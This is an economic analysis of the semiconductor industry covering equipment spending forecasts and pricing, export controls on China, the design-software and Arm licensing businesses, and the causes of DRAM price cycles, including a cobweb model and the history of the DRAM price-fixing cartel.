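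Lam raised its estimate of 2026 wafer fabrication equipment spending from $135 billion in January (MarketBeat, *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*) to $140 billion in April (JBizNews, *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call*). By October it expected about $155 billion in 2026 and more than $200 billion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027*, 2026), with DRAM growing fastest. Lam's 2027 figure is at least $25 billion above SEMI's, but it is three months newer, and the two may not cover exactly the same machines.

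An increase from $155 billion to $200 billion is 29%. In the model above, orders would rise that much if chip capacity grew by 22% a year instead of 20%, so the forecast doesn't require an extraordinary change in chip output. But if capacity growth returned to 20% the year after, orders would rise by only about 13%, and if it slowed much further, they would fall. This sensitivity makes forecasts for 2028 unreliable. In a spring forecast limited to factories that use 300-millimetre wafers, SEMI expected spending to grow by 3% in 2028. Its July forecast, which covers a wider range of equipment, has 14% growth.

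SEMI expects China to remain the largest market through 2028, but its July forecast gives no dollar figure for the country. China provided 26% of Applied's systems and service revenue in the quarter to July. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) puts Lam's Chinese sales at $2.88 billion in the quarter to September, or 35% of its total revenue. For the two companies together, the share was about 30%, which is only a rough guide to the whole market because ASML and KLA sell a different mix of machines.

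### Why machine prices rise slowly

A DRAM maker could afford to pay far more for its machines. Suppose the machines needed to process 1,000 wafers a month cost $150 million, and each wafer yields 25,000 gigabits of conventional DRAM. At the third-quarter average of $1.92 per gigabit, those machines would produce $576 million of memory a year. A 20% price increase would cost the DRAM maker $30 million, or 19 days of revenue from that memory. ASML could presumably raise prices even more on EUV machines, since nobody else sells them.

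Equipment makers have several reasons not to exploit shortages. They sell most of their advanced machines to a handful of companies, chiefly TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel, and must deal with them for decades. A chipmaker normally uses the same model of machine for a given step in all its factories, because changing it could reduce yields. This protects the supplier for several years, but the chipmaker chooses again for each new process and may pass over a supplier that exploited the last shortage. ASML is less likely than the others to be replaced, although its customers can still delay adopting a new machine, as TSMC is doing with High-NA lithography.

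Equipment makers and chipmakers agree on a machine's specification and price long before delivery, often as part of a plan for several factories. Lithography machines, for example, have no spot market. Many of the machines that arrive during a shortage therefore carry prices set before it. Chipmakers also know that memory prices can collapse within two years, so they won't base what they pay for a machine that lasts 20 years on one exceptional quarter.

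Each machine also brings in years of income from parts, repairs and upgrades. Applied's service division had revenue of $1.8 billion in the quarter to July, a fifth of the company's total. Lam's revenue from everything other than new systems was about $2.5 billion in the quarter to September, or 30% of its total.

Service income makes it riskier for an equipment supplier to raise prices, because each lost sale also loses future service profit. Suppose a machine sells for $10 million and earns the supplier a profit of $4 million. Servicing it earns another $300,000 of profit a year for 15 years, worth about $2.3 million today at a 10% discount rate. Raising the price by 10% would leave the supplier better off only if it lost less than about 14% of its sales. Without the service income, the limit would be 20%.

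Customers and suppliers also develop machines together. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy shares in ASML and help pay for EUV research, long before the machines were ready for production. Applied has just opened a research centre in Silicon Valley, EPIC, where chipmakers can test its new machines early. *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (권, 2026) reports 15 partnerships there, including new ones with Intel and the Japanese NAND maker Kioxia. Chipmakers that reveal their plans years in advance expect the supplier not to use that information to charge as much as it can.

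Even so, equipment prices are rising. Three years ago Applied began setting prices by what a machine is worth to the customer, which it calls value-based pricing. It says it now earns more on both new and existing products. Its adjusted gross margin rose from 48.1% to 50.6% in the year to October, according to 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026). If unit costs and the mix of products stayed the same, a 5% price increase would explain the entire rise in margin. If unit costs rose by 5%, prices would have had to rise by about 10%. By comparison, the average price of DRAM rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level over roughly the same period.

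In the year to July, Applied's quarterly revenue grew by about $1.8 billion, and 47% of the increase became operating profit, compared with about 90% at SK hynix. Equipment makers have earned more in this boom mainly by selling more machines. ASML's gross margin was between about 50% and 53% every year from 2021 to 2025, and KLA's has been around 60% for years. Margins this high before the shortage suggest a lasting advantage rather than extra profit from scarcity.

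### What limits new capacity

In January 2026 Lam said that a shortage of clean-room space was holding back chipmakers' spending on machines and would push much of the year's growth into the second half. By August Applied's customers had found ways around some of the space constraints and were asking for many more machines in 2026. The supply of machines then became a constraint as well. In October TSMC described equipment supply as tight, according to Wallstreetcn's report on its investor call. Lam expects that clean-room space and some components could be constraints in 2027.

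The times below are rough ranges for advanced factories.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building and clean room | 18 months to 3 years |
| Most machines, from order to delivery | 6–12 months |
| EUV machine, from order to delivery | 12–18 months |
| Installation and adjustment | 9–12 months |

A chipmaker with an empty clean room therefore needs 15 to 30 months to add output. Starting with bare land, it needs more than two years and possibly four, even if every machine arrives as soon as the building is ready. TSMC hopes to be faster in Tainan, where it has other factories nearby. The bottleneck changes along the way, and a delay in one step can leave everything else idle. For example, a factory without lithography machines can't finish any chips, even if it has every other machine.

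Chipmakers can get more from the space they have by buying smaller or faster machines. A new Applied deposition machine for DRAM takes up 20% less clean-room space than the company's earlier products, so a factory can fit 25% more machines into the same area. Applied also sells monitoring software and services that help customers raise yields and so make more usable chips without any construction.

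Parts production is harder to speed up. ASML relies on one company, Zeiss of Germany, for the almost perfectly smooth mirrors in its EUV machines. Makers of less exotic parts such as pumps and valves could expand more easily, but the accelerator principle affects them twice. In the first table, machine orders fall from 30 to 21.6 in the third year. A parts maker with enough capacity for 30 machines would then have no reason to expand for several years, so it will want firm commitments before it adds a factory.

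Applied's largest customers now give it rolling forecasts for the next eight quarters, along with longer-term commitments. Applied passes information about future demand on to its suppliers. It also hired more than 1,500 people for manufacturing and customer support in the quarter to July, since every new machine needs trained engineers to install and maintain it.

Applied wants to be able to produce twice as many systems per quarter by 2028 as it did in mid-2026. SEMI expects the wafer equipment market to grow by only 39% between 2026 and 2028, so to use all that capacity Applied would need to gain a lot of market share or see a much bigger market than SEMI expects. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) gives some reason for confidence, reporting that Applied's chip-equipment business is on course to grow by more than 40% this year. But the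 forecasts chipmakers give Applied are not orders, and chipmakers can cut them much faster than Applied can shrink its factories.

### Export controls and Chinese toolmakers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have added their own controls. ASML has never had permission to ship an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers can still buy many machines for older processes, and Applied expects its Chinese revenue to grow this year, mostly because of factories for 28-nanometre logic chips.

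China's share of Applied's revenue peaked at 45% in early 2024, when Chinese chipmakers were stocking up, and had fallen to 29% by late 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Materials, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The share has since dropped to 26% because sales elsewhere grew faster, even though Applied's quarterly sales to China rose from about $2.0 billion to $2.3 billion.

Lam's experience shows how hard it is to predict the effect of the controls. In October 2025, it expected new export limits to reduce spending by Chinese customers in 2026 (Statementdog, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*) and China's share of its revenue to fall below 30% (Investing.com, *Earnings call transcript*). In the quarter to September 2026, the share was 35%. Washington suspended one of the limits in November 2025, which may explain part of the difference. Chinese chipmakers also have good reason to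 buy early if they expect tighter rules.

Export controls cost equipment makers less during a shortage. Suppose a supplier can build 100 machines a year, and customers outside China want 90 while Chinese customers want 30. A ban on sales to China reduces its sales from 100 to 90. If demand outside China then falls to 60, the supplier would sell 90 machines without the ban but only 60 with it. The full cost of today's controls may not appear until AI spending slows.

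By then, Chinese toolmakers will probably be stronger. Naura sells deposition and etching machines, and AMEC specialises in etching. Both compete most directly with Lam, Applied and Tokyo Electron. A Chinese chipmaker that can't be sure of getting spare parts from an American supplier may choose a domestic machine even if it is slower or less precise. The foreign supplier then loses the service income as well as the sale, and the Chinese toolmaker gets the factory experience it needs to improve. China is much further behind in lithography and advanced inspection, so ASML and KLA face less competition from Chinese toolmakers, though the controls still reduce their sales.

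The largest gain from the export controls may go to the memory makers SK hynix, Samsung and Micron rather than to equipment makers. China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, could expand faster and make better HBM if it could buy the most advanced equipment. By slowing CXMT down, the controls help keep memory scarce, and those three companies get most of the benefit.

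## Design software and licensed chip designs

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and often add ready-made blocks licensed from Arm and others. These suppliers earn more when companies design more chips, but making more copies of an existing chip raises little besides their royalty income.

### From specification to factory

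A chip starts as a specification of what it must do and how much power it may use. Engineers describe its behaviour in a language that resembles program code, and verification software simulates the design to find mistakes. Other programs translate the code into logic gates, place the gates on the chip and route the wires between them. The final checks, called signoff, test whether signals arrive on time and whether the layout follows the foundry's rules. The designer then sends the layout to the foundry for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

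Verifying a chip design takes a huge amount of computing. A two-gigahertz chip goes through two billion clock cycles in one second. A software simulator that runs 100 cycles a second for a large chip would take 231 days to simulate that second. An emulator, a machine that imitates the design with programmable chips, can run about a million cycles a second and would finish in 33 minutes.

If a mistake gets through, the designer has to correct the layout, repeat the checks, pay for new masks and wait months for new wafers. A full set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, but the delay usually costs far more. The custom accelerator in the earlier example saved its owner $20,000 per chip before design costs. If a cloud provider planned to install 250,000 a year and a mistake delayed the chips by four months, it would have to buy about 83,000 Nvidia chips instead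 and lose $1.7 billion in savings. New masks costing $30 million would add less than 2% to that loss.

Some errors are cheaper to fix because engineers need to change only a few layers or can avoid the faulty part in software. In 2024 Nvidia changed a mask for its Blackwell GPU because too few chips worked, although the design functioned.

The cost of mistakes makes customers reluctant to try unproven tools. Foundries also test and certify design software for each new process, so a supplier has to work with them years before customers use the process. Siemens entered the market in 2017 by buying Mentor Graphics, and is strongest in the final checks of a chip's layout. Synopsys and Cadence cover nearly every design step and compete hard when contracts come up for renewal. In its latest quarter, Cadence won 16 customers or projects for its complete set of digital design and signoff tools.

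### What customers pay for

| Payment | Usual terms | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Software licence | About three years, for a set number of copies in use at once | Engineers and designs |
| Emulator | Sale on delivery, or rental | Size and complexity of designs |
| Licence for a ready-made block | Fee per design, or access for several years | Number of designs |
| Royalty | A fixed sum or a share of the price of each chip | Chips sold and their price |

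The industry calls the ready-made blocks IP, short for intellectual property. They include processor cores and the circuits that connect a chip to memory or to other chips.

Most income from software licences arrives evenly over the contract, so a boom takes time to raise revenue. If a third of customers renew each year and every renewal is 20% larger, revenue rises by less than 7% in the first year. The same delay slows the fall in revenue when customers cut back. Recurring revenue was 82% of Synopsys's total in the quarter to July and 79% of Cadence's in the quarter to September. Cadence's share fell from 82% a year earlier because sales of emulators and IP booked on delivery grew by roughly 40%, while recurring revenue grew by 18%.

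Cadence's order backlog, the contracted revenue it hasn't yet recorded, was $8.2 billion at the end of September. That was 17% more than the $7.0 billion a year earlier and equal to about 15 months of revenue. Synopsys had collected $2.7 billion from customers in advance by the end of July.

### When shipments double but designs don't

Suppose a company has 2,000 engineers and two accelerators in development, and sells a million chips a year for $30,000 each. The table shows what it would pay design suppliers each year, using invented prices.

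| Payment ($ million) | At first | Twice the shipments | Twice the designs and engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Emulators | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| IP licences | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Royalties, $20 per chip | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| **Total** | **120** | **140** | **220** |

Doubling shipments adds $30 billion to the company's sales but only $20 million, or 17%, to what it pays its design suppliers. Doubling the number of designs raises those payments by 83% even if the company sells no more chips, though in practice it would reuse some work and the increase would be smaller. If the royalty were a share of the chip's price and that price also rose by 20%, royalties in the middle column would reach $48 million.

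### Growth and custom accelerators

Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October. Most design suppliers grew much more slowly.

| Business | Quarter ended (2026) | Revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, design software and emulators | 31 July | $1,283 million | 8% |
| Synopsys, IP | 31 July | $474 million | 11% |
| Cadence, design software and emulators | 30 September | $1,127 million | 20% |
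| Cadence, IP | 30 September | $245 million | 24% |
| Arm, licences and other | 30 September | $773 million | 50% |
| Arm, royalties | 30 September | $670 million | 8% |

The Synopsys figures come from the financial supplement in Synopsys (2026), and the Arm figures from 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026). Cadence's growth rates come from Design And Reuse's *Cadence Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, and its dollar figures are based on the revenue shares in Pham's *Cadence Design Systems (CDNS) Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Synopsys's total revenue grew by 42%, but most of the growth came from Ansys, an engineering simulation software maker it bought in July 2025.

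At these rates, Synopsys and Cadence together take in about $12.5 billion a year from chip design tools and IP. If we assume that chip designers worldwide spend $120–180 billion a year on research and development, the two companies receive 7–10% of that spending. The $3.1 billion they take in each quarter from all their customers is about a third of Nvidia's quarterly operating expenses.

Custom accelerators have brought in new customers. Cadence reports growing use of its tools by cloud providers, and Amazon signed a multi-year IP agreement with Synopsys in September. OpenAI has samples of its Jalapeño chip running in the lab, according to Technology Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Jalapeño Chip and Secures Major HP Deal*. Synopsys also wants to earn more from each design by tailoring its IP to a customer's chip instead of selling only standard blocks. It expects total revenue to grow by about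 15% in the financial year ending in October 2027, according to Design And Reuse's *Synopsys Details Growth Strategy and Long-term Financial Model at 2026 Investor Day*.

The effect on total demand looks modest so far. Synopsys's IP revenue in the latest quarter was no higher than its quarterly average of $477 million in the 2024 financial year. The Americas, where most of the large cloud providers are based, account for 43% of Cadence's revenue, the same as a year ago. Ten new customers as large as the company in the example would add only $1 billion a year before royalties, or 8% of the two suppliers' combined sales.

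Design software needs hardly any physical capital, so whether it earns an economic profit depends mainly on how we treat acquisitions. Synopsys's invested capital was $37.6 billion on its July balance sheet (Synopsys, 2026), slightly less than its goodwill and other intangible assets. With a 20% tax rate and a 10% cost of capital, Synopsys made an economic loss of about $0.7 billion in the quarter. Excluding the acquired assets and their write-down, it made an economic profit of about $0.6 billion, roughly 1% of Nvidia's.

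Design software is not in short supply, because another copy costs almost nothing to produce. A customer who dislikes Synopsys's price can also ask Cadence for an offer. This limits what suppliers can charge, even though Marshall's conditions suggest they could charge much more because the software is essential and cheap relative to the final product. Cadence's adjusted operating margin was 44.1% in the latest quarter, compared with 44.8% two years earlier, so its high profitability predates most of the boom and seems to reflect a lasting advantage.

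### Arm's licences and royalties

Arm licenses finished processor cores and the right to design cores that run the same software. Most of its recent growth came from licence fees (Hsiao, 2026, *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*). These fees depend heavily on when large contracts begin, so the yearly value of Arm's licence contracts is a better guide to underlying demand than the 50% jump in licence fees in a single quarter. That yearly value rose by only 12%, to $1.79 billion.

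*〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* reports that Arm's royalties were about $51 million below analysts' forecasts (羅, 2026). Data-centre royalties doubled, but expensive memory hurt phone sales, which matter more to Arm. Licensees reported shipping more than 10 billion chips in the quarter, 1.5 billion more than a year earlier. Arm charges higher rates for its newest designs, but the average royalty per chip fell from about 7.3 cents to 6.7 cents, probably because many of the additional chips were cheap.

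Arm-based chips' share of servers at the largest cloud providers rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, by Arm's count. Arm is now also selling its own data-centre processor, the AGI CPU, with the first commercial deliveries due in early 2027. It expects up to $2 billion of revenue from the chip over two financial years. Selling a whole chip brings in far more than a royalty, but Arm has to pay for manufacturing, which will lower its 97% gross margin. Arm will also compete with licensees such as Nvidia.

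### Will AI agents need more software or fewer engineers?

AI agents can write design code, run the tools, read the results and try again. An engineer might test five layouts in a week, while an agent could test 50 overnight. Each attempt uses simulation and layout software, so suppliers hope to sell more of it per engineer. The agent's work must still pass the same checks as a human's, and Synopsys and Cadence sell the software that runs those checks.

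But if each engineer gets more done, customers may need fewer of them. Synopsys (2026) reports that AI tools roughly doubled productivity at AMD and cut its overall design costs to a fifth. This is a supplier's account of its own product, and it is consistent with either view. If the company in the example needed only 1,000 engineers, its software licences would fall from $60 million to $30 million. It would also save $250 million in pay, assuming $250,000 per engineer, so it could easily afford another $30 million in usage charges, but suppliers would find it difficult to get customers to agree to them.

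Lower design costs could also make more chips worth designing. If these costs fell to a fifth, the cloud provider in the earlier example would need to use only 20,000 custom accelerators, instead of 100,000, to recover them. AMD's reported saving may not apply to all the costs of such a project, but even a smaller saving would let more companies consider designing their own chips.

Suppliers are already changing how they charge. *Synopsys CEO eyes subscription-plus-token model in AI Agentic era* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, was considering a subscription plus a charge for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. By its investor day on 30 September, Synopsys planned to combine subscriptions with usage charges for its tools, agents and platform. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q2 FY 2026* warns that the change adds to the risks the company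 faces while it absorbs Ansys. Usage charges also make income less predictable, and a supplier that provides the AI model has to pay for the computing.

Cadence has more than 100 customers trying or using its agents. It has launched Maestro, a set of AI models for chip design, which it says needs a fifth as many tokens as general-purpose models. Synopsys is developing a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, with OpenAI. Customers can connect Synopsys's agents to their own AI systems.

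New entrants are more likely to compete for control of the agent than to replace the tools it uses. AI makes it cheaper to write a rival layout program, but its developer would still need foundry certification and customers willing to risk a failed chip by using it. But an AI company that supplied the agent could send each job to whichever vendor's tool was cheaper. OpenAI would be well placed to do that because it designs chips as well as AI models.

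So far there is no sign that paid seats are falling. Cadence's recurring revenue rose by 18%, partly through an acquisition, and its backlog is at a record high. Multi-year contracts would hide the start of a decline, so renewals in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test.

### Nvidia's stake in Synopsys

Synopsys (2025) announced in December 2025 that Nvidia had bought $2 billion of its shares. Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia And Synopsys Form Strategic Partnership In $2 Billion Deal* gives the price as $414.79 per share. At that price, Nvidia got about 4.8 million shares, or 2.5% of the company. Synopsys received the money while it was paying down the debt it took on to buy Ansys. It repaid $3.5 billion in the nine months to July.

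Nvidia wants Synopsys's simulation programs, including those for aircraft and cars, to run on its GPUs instead of ordinary processors, which would give engineering companies a reason to buy GPUs. It invested in laser makers partly to secure their future output, which isn't a concern with software. Nvidia's 2.5% stake in Synopsys gives it little control, and the partnership isn't exclusive, according to NAFEMS's *NVIDIA and Synopsys announce strategic partnership to revolutionize engineering and design*. Synopsys also has a strong reason to treat AMD and Google fairly, because they could move work to Cadence.

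### The 2025 restrictions on sales to China

In late May 2025 the United States began requiring licences to sell chip design software to China. It lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce in which China eased its own limits on rare earth exports. The software was valuable enough for the two governments to bargain over, but its makers had little say in how the US government used it.

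Synopsys's revenue from China rose from $158 million in the quarter to April to $247 million in the quarter to July, which included the period of restrictions. Existing contracts and purchases made after the restrictions ended may explain the rise. Synopsys's worldwide IP revenue fell by 11% between the same two quarters. *Sassine Ghazi 2026 Letter to Stakeholders* (Ghazi, 2026) blames the company's problems that year partly on export restrictions and partly on changes in the IP market. Cadence's Chinese sales rebounded once the restrictions ended, which suggests that customers had no adequate replacement. Cadence also took a $128.5 million charge in 2025 to settle a separate case over earlier exports.

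China now provides about 10% of Synopsys's revenue and 16% of Cadence's, together roughly $517 million a quarter. If the two companies lost those sales and couldn't cut costs, their combined adjusted operating profit would fall by about 30%. Synopsys assumes no further changes to export controls in its current forecasts. Even a short ban gives Chinese chip designers a reason to use domestic software such as Empyrean's, at least for older processes, where mistakes cost less.

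## Why memory prices move in cycles

SK hynix's operating margin fell from 57% in late 2018 to 3% a year later, and rose from −67% in early 2023 to 80% this autumn. Design-software firms, by contrast, earn much the same margin every year. The usual explanation for the swings in memory is that new factories take years to build, so the capacity that makers add in response to a shortage arrives after the shortage has ended. A second explanation is that three companies make nearly all the world's DRAM and hold back supply to keep prices high.

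### From shortage to glut

A memory shortage begins when demand grows faster than makers expected in their last factory plans. Makers can't produce much more for at least 15 months, and possibly for four years if they have to start with bare land. Until then, the price has to rise far enough to make some buyers give up, which takes a large increase because memory is hard to do without.

When memory prices are high, all the makers have the cash to expand. Each gains by expanding even when expansion hurts them as a group, so they all order machines and the new capacity arrives at about the same time. Standard DRAM chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so when a maker with unsold chips cuts its price, the others have to match it.

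The price of memory can fall well below the full cost of production before makers stop producing it. Suppose a gigabit costs 30 cents to make, of which 12 cents is cash for materials, power and wages and 18 cents is depreciation on machines the maker has already bought. At a price of 20 cents, the maker loses 10 cents on every gigabit, but it would lose 18 cents if it shut the factory, because the machines would still depreciate. Shutting down saves money only if the price falls below the cash cost of 12 cents.

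SK hynix came close to that point in the first quarter of 2023. It lost 3.4 trillion won on 5.1 trillion won of revenue, but its depreciation was about as large as the loss, so its sales roughly covered its cash costs.

Some factories keep running for a while even when prices fall below cash cost. A wafer spends about three months in production, so stopping halfway wastes the work already done, and restarting idle machines takes time. DRAM keeps for months, so a maker can store chips and hope for a better price, although the stored chips then delay the recovery. Cash cost per bit falls as newer processes fit more bits on each wafer, which is one reason the price per bit tends to fall lower in each slump than in the last.

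### A model with a two-year delay

Economists call the simplest model of this process the cobweb model, and first used it for farm products such as pigs. In this version, output and price both start at 100. Each extra unit of output lowers the price by 2 points, and each extra point on the price raises output by 0.4 units two years later:

**price = demand level − 2 × output**

**output = 60 + 0.4 × price two years earlier**

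The demand level starts at 300 and jumps permanently to 390 in year 1. Output can't change for two years, so the price rises to 390 − 200 = 190. The capacity that makers order at that price raises output to 136 in year 3, and the price falls to 118. At that price, makers invest much less, so output drops to 107 in year 5 and the price rises to 176.

The table adds two cases in which makers respond more strongly to the price. Output starts at 100 in all three.

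| Price in years | Response of 0.4 | Response of 0.5 | Response of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 3–4 | 118 | 100 | 82 |
| 5–6 | 176 | 190 | 212 |
| 7–8 | 130 | 100 | 56 |
| 9–10 | 166 | 190 | 243 |

Whether the swings shrink or grow depends on the response of output multiplied by the effect of output on the price. In the first case the product is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so each swing is 80% as large as the one before and the price settles at 150. If the product is exactly 1, the swings continue forever at the same size, and if it is above 1, they grow. Demand matters as much as investment. If an extra unit of output lowered the price by 3 points instead of 2, even the weakest response in the table would produce growing swings.

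A two-year delay therefore gives a four-year cycle of two years of high prices, then two of low ones. Demand for memory grows in most years, so the output figures make more sense as deviations from a rising trend. The drop from 136 to 107 then means makers stop expanding for a time, not that they close a fifth of their factories.

The economist Mordecai Ezekiel described the same three cases. He also warned that not every commodity cycle fits the cobweb model, according to *Stability of Cobweb economic model involving Hilfer fractional derivative* (2020).

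### What changes if makers look ahead

The memory makers in the model do not learn from past cycles. In the middle column, they expand every time the price reaches 190, although it has fallen to 100 after every previous expansion. Anyone who had seen one cycle could make large profits by investing during the slump.

If these makers could forecast perfectly, they would add just enough capacity for the price to reach 145 in year 3 and stay there. The price would still be 190 in the first two years, because they couldn't build the new capacity any faster.

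Gluts also occur when makers choose output as well as they can but are uncertain about future demand. Suppose that in year 1 there is an even chance that demand will fall back to its old level by year 3. Makers who plan for the average outcome raise output to 111. The price is then 168 if demand lasts and 78 if it doesn't, so half the time they end up with a slump.

The best evidence on forward-looking investment comes from shipping, where ships also take years to build and last for decades. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) estimated a model in which shipowners consider future earnings before they buy or scrap a ship. Removing construction delays from the model lowered prices. The delays got longer when many owners ordered at once, as delays for chipmaking machines do. *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (2015) found that construction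 delays make it optimal for owners to wait for a higher price before ordering, and argued that this helps explain booms and busts.

But investors' mistakes also seem to contribute to cycles. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* finds that high earnings lead to heavy investment and then to low returns. Its model fits the data only if shipowners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does and partly overlook how much their competitors are building.

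Each large memory maker has only two large competitors to watch, so it should be less likely to misjudge how much capacity they will add. Memory makers also don't all base their investment on the current price. In 2023 SK hynix cut its capital spending by more than half, while Samsung spent about 48 trillion won on its semiconductor business, roughly as much as the year before. Demand is harder to predict than competitors' capacity, and a mistake about it can take two years to correct.

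### The cycles of 2016–19 and 2020–23

The table uses the contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, tracked by TrendForce's price service DRAMeXchange, and SK hynix's results, which include NAND flash.

| | 2016–19 | 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the rise | about $3 (mid-2016) | $2.85 (end of 2020) |
| Highest price | $8.19 (September 2018) | $4.10 (September 2021) |
| Lowest price afterwards | $2.81 (October 2019) | $1.30 (August 2023) |
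| Fall from peak to trough | 66% in 13 months | 68% in 23 months |
| SK hynix's best operating margin | 57% (Q3 2018) | 35% (Q3 2021) |
| SK hynix's worst operating margin | 3% (Q4 2019) | −67% (Q1 2023) |
| SK hynix's capital spending | 6 trillion won in 2016, 17 trillion in 2018, 13 trillion in 2019 | 10 trillion won in 2020, 19 trillion in 2022, less than half that in 2023 |

In 2016 memory makers had just come out of a weak period and had added little capacity. Phones then began to carry more memory, cloud providers built data centres quickly, and memory prices nearly tripled in a little over two years. SK hynix also nearly tripled its capital spending. When cloud providers paused their purchases in late 2018, prices fell to slightly below their starting level in 13 months.

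The next upswing was much smaller. People bought laptops to work from home during the pandemic, and the price rose by 44% in 2021. Makers still invested heavily, and SK hynix's spending peaked in 2022, a year after the price did. By then households had the computers they needed, and inflation was leaving them less to spend. Sales of PCs and phones fell while memory output was still growing.

The size of the boom did not predict how bad the slump would be. Prices rose far more in the first cycle than in the second, but SK hynix stayed profitable throughout the first slump in 2019 and lost 7.7 trillion won in the second in 2023. The second slump started from a lower price, so a fall of similar size took prices much closer to cash cost. A maker can better judge how bad the next slump could be by comparing today's price with its costs as well as with the last peak.

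### Stockpiling and double ordering

Customers make the swings larger by buying ahead when they expect higher prices. A server maker that uses 100 units of memory a quarter might normally keep four weeks' supply. If it decides that 12 weeks' supply would be safer and builds up the extra stock over two quarters, its purchases rise to 131 units a quarter. If it later goes back to four weeks' supply at the same speed, its purchases fall by 47%, to 69 units a quarter, although it still uses 100.

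Double ordering also makes demand look higher than it is. During a shortage, a customer may place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one when the other arrives, or order more than it needs. If suppliers deliver only 80% of what customers order, a customer that needs 100 units may order 125. When every customer does this, demand looks 25% higher than it is and suppliers can fill only 64% of orders, so the shortage looks worse and customers order still more. Makers may then build factories for demand that doesn't exist, and when deliveries improve and they most need orders, the extra ones disappear.

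Nobody publishes a reliable count of duplicate orders, but unwanted stock appears in memory makers' accounts. SK hynix's inventory grew from about 9 trillion won to nearly 16 trillion during 2022, even though chip prices were falling. Its customers were using up their own stocks at the same time, so prices could not recover until both makers' and customers' stocks had run down.

### Which signals turned first

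| Signal | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Spot price peaks | early 2018 | March 2021 |
| SK hynix's share price peaks | May 2018 | March 2021 |
| Contract price starts to fall | October 2018 | October 2021 |
| SK hynix's capital spending falls | 2019 | 2023 |
| Contract price reaches its low | October 2019 | August 2023 |

The spot price turned more than six months before the contract price in both cycles. Spot buyers can stop buying the day they have enough, while large customers negotiate contract prices monthly or quarterly and may accept another increase to protect their supply. The share price also turned early, presumably because investors were watching the spot price.

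Profits were no use as a warning in 2018, because SK hynix's best quarter ended just as contract prices began to fall. Customers' comments about their inventories were more useful but came late. In September 2021, Micron said that some PC makers were buying less memory because they couldn't get other parts, and contract prices fell the next month.

Only a small share of DRAM trades at spot prices, so a few dealers clearing old stock can move those prices. The spot price also had a much shorter lead in the 2023 recovery, when it turned up only about a month before the contract price. Two cycles are too few to establish a rule.

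### Can three makers hold back supply?

DRAM makers have run a cartel before. The Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty for Participating in DRAM Price-Fixing* (2006) describes how sales executives agreed on prices for large computer makers from April 2001 to June 2002. They exchanged sales figures to check that everyone kept to the agreement, and coordinated their bids in two Sun Microsystems auctions. The department charged four companies and 17 individuals and secured more than $731 million in fines.

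| Company | US criminal fine | EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million | €145.7 million |
| Hynix (now SK hynix) | $185 million | €51.5 million |
| Infineon | $160 million | €56.7 million |
| Elpida | $84 million | €8.5 million, jointly with NEC and Hitachi |
| Micron | none | none |

Micron escaped US prosecution by cooperating, according to InternetNews' *Samsung Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing*, although one of its sales managers pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. Micron also revealed the price-fixing cartel to European regulators. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) names ten participants, dates the cartel from July 1998 to June 2002 and puts the total fine at €331 million. In the United States, buyers received $345 million from a civil suit that began in 2002, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

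The cartel did not end the cycle, as DRAM revenue fell by roughly 60% in 2001 while the executives were fixing prices. But ten producers are harder to coordinate than three, and bankruptcies and mergers have since removed most of those outside the top three.

Three makers could also restrain supply without communicating. The next table shows the change in a maker's cash profit, per $100 of its revenue, if it cuts output by 5%. As before, we assume that a 1% change in supply moves the price by 2%.

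| Cash costs per $100 of revenue | Only a maker with 38% of the market cuts | All makers cut |
|---|---|---|
| $70 (slump) | +$2.10 | +$8.00 |
| $10 (boom) | −$0.90 | +$5.00 |

In a slump, a large memory maker gains from cutting output even if no other maker does, but in a boom, cutting output loses it money unless the others also cut. The production cuts of 2022 and 2023 are therefore weak evidence that the makers agreed to limit supply, since they were losing huge sums at the time. It would be much better evidence if they refused to produce more at record prices when they had the capacity to do so.

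### The dismissed cases and the 2026 lawsuit

American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply but allows them to make similar decisions independently. The lawsuits over the 2016–18 boom failed because of that distinction. The law firm Hagens Berman accused the three makers of limiting supply and cited a 47% price rise in 2017, according to the forum report *Samsung, Micron, and Hynix Accused of DRAM Price Fixing*. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a related complaint in 2022. Direct buyers of DRAM then dropped their own appeal, according to *Making History*, an account by Samsung's lawyers at O'Melveny.

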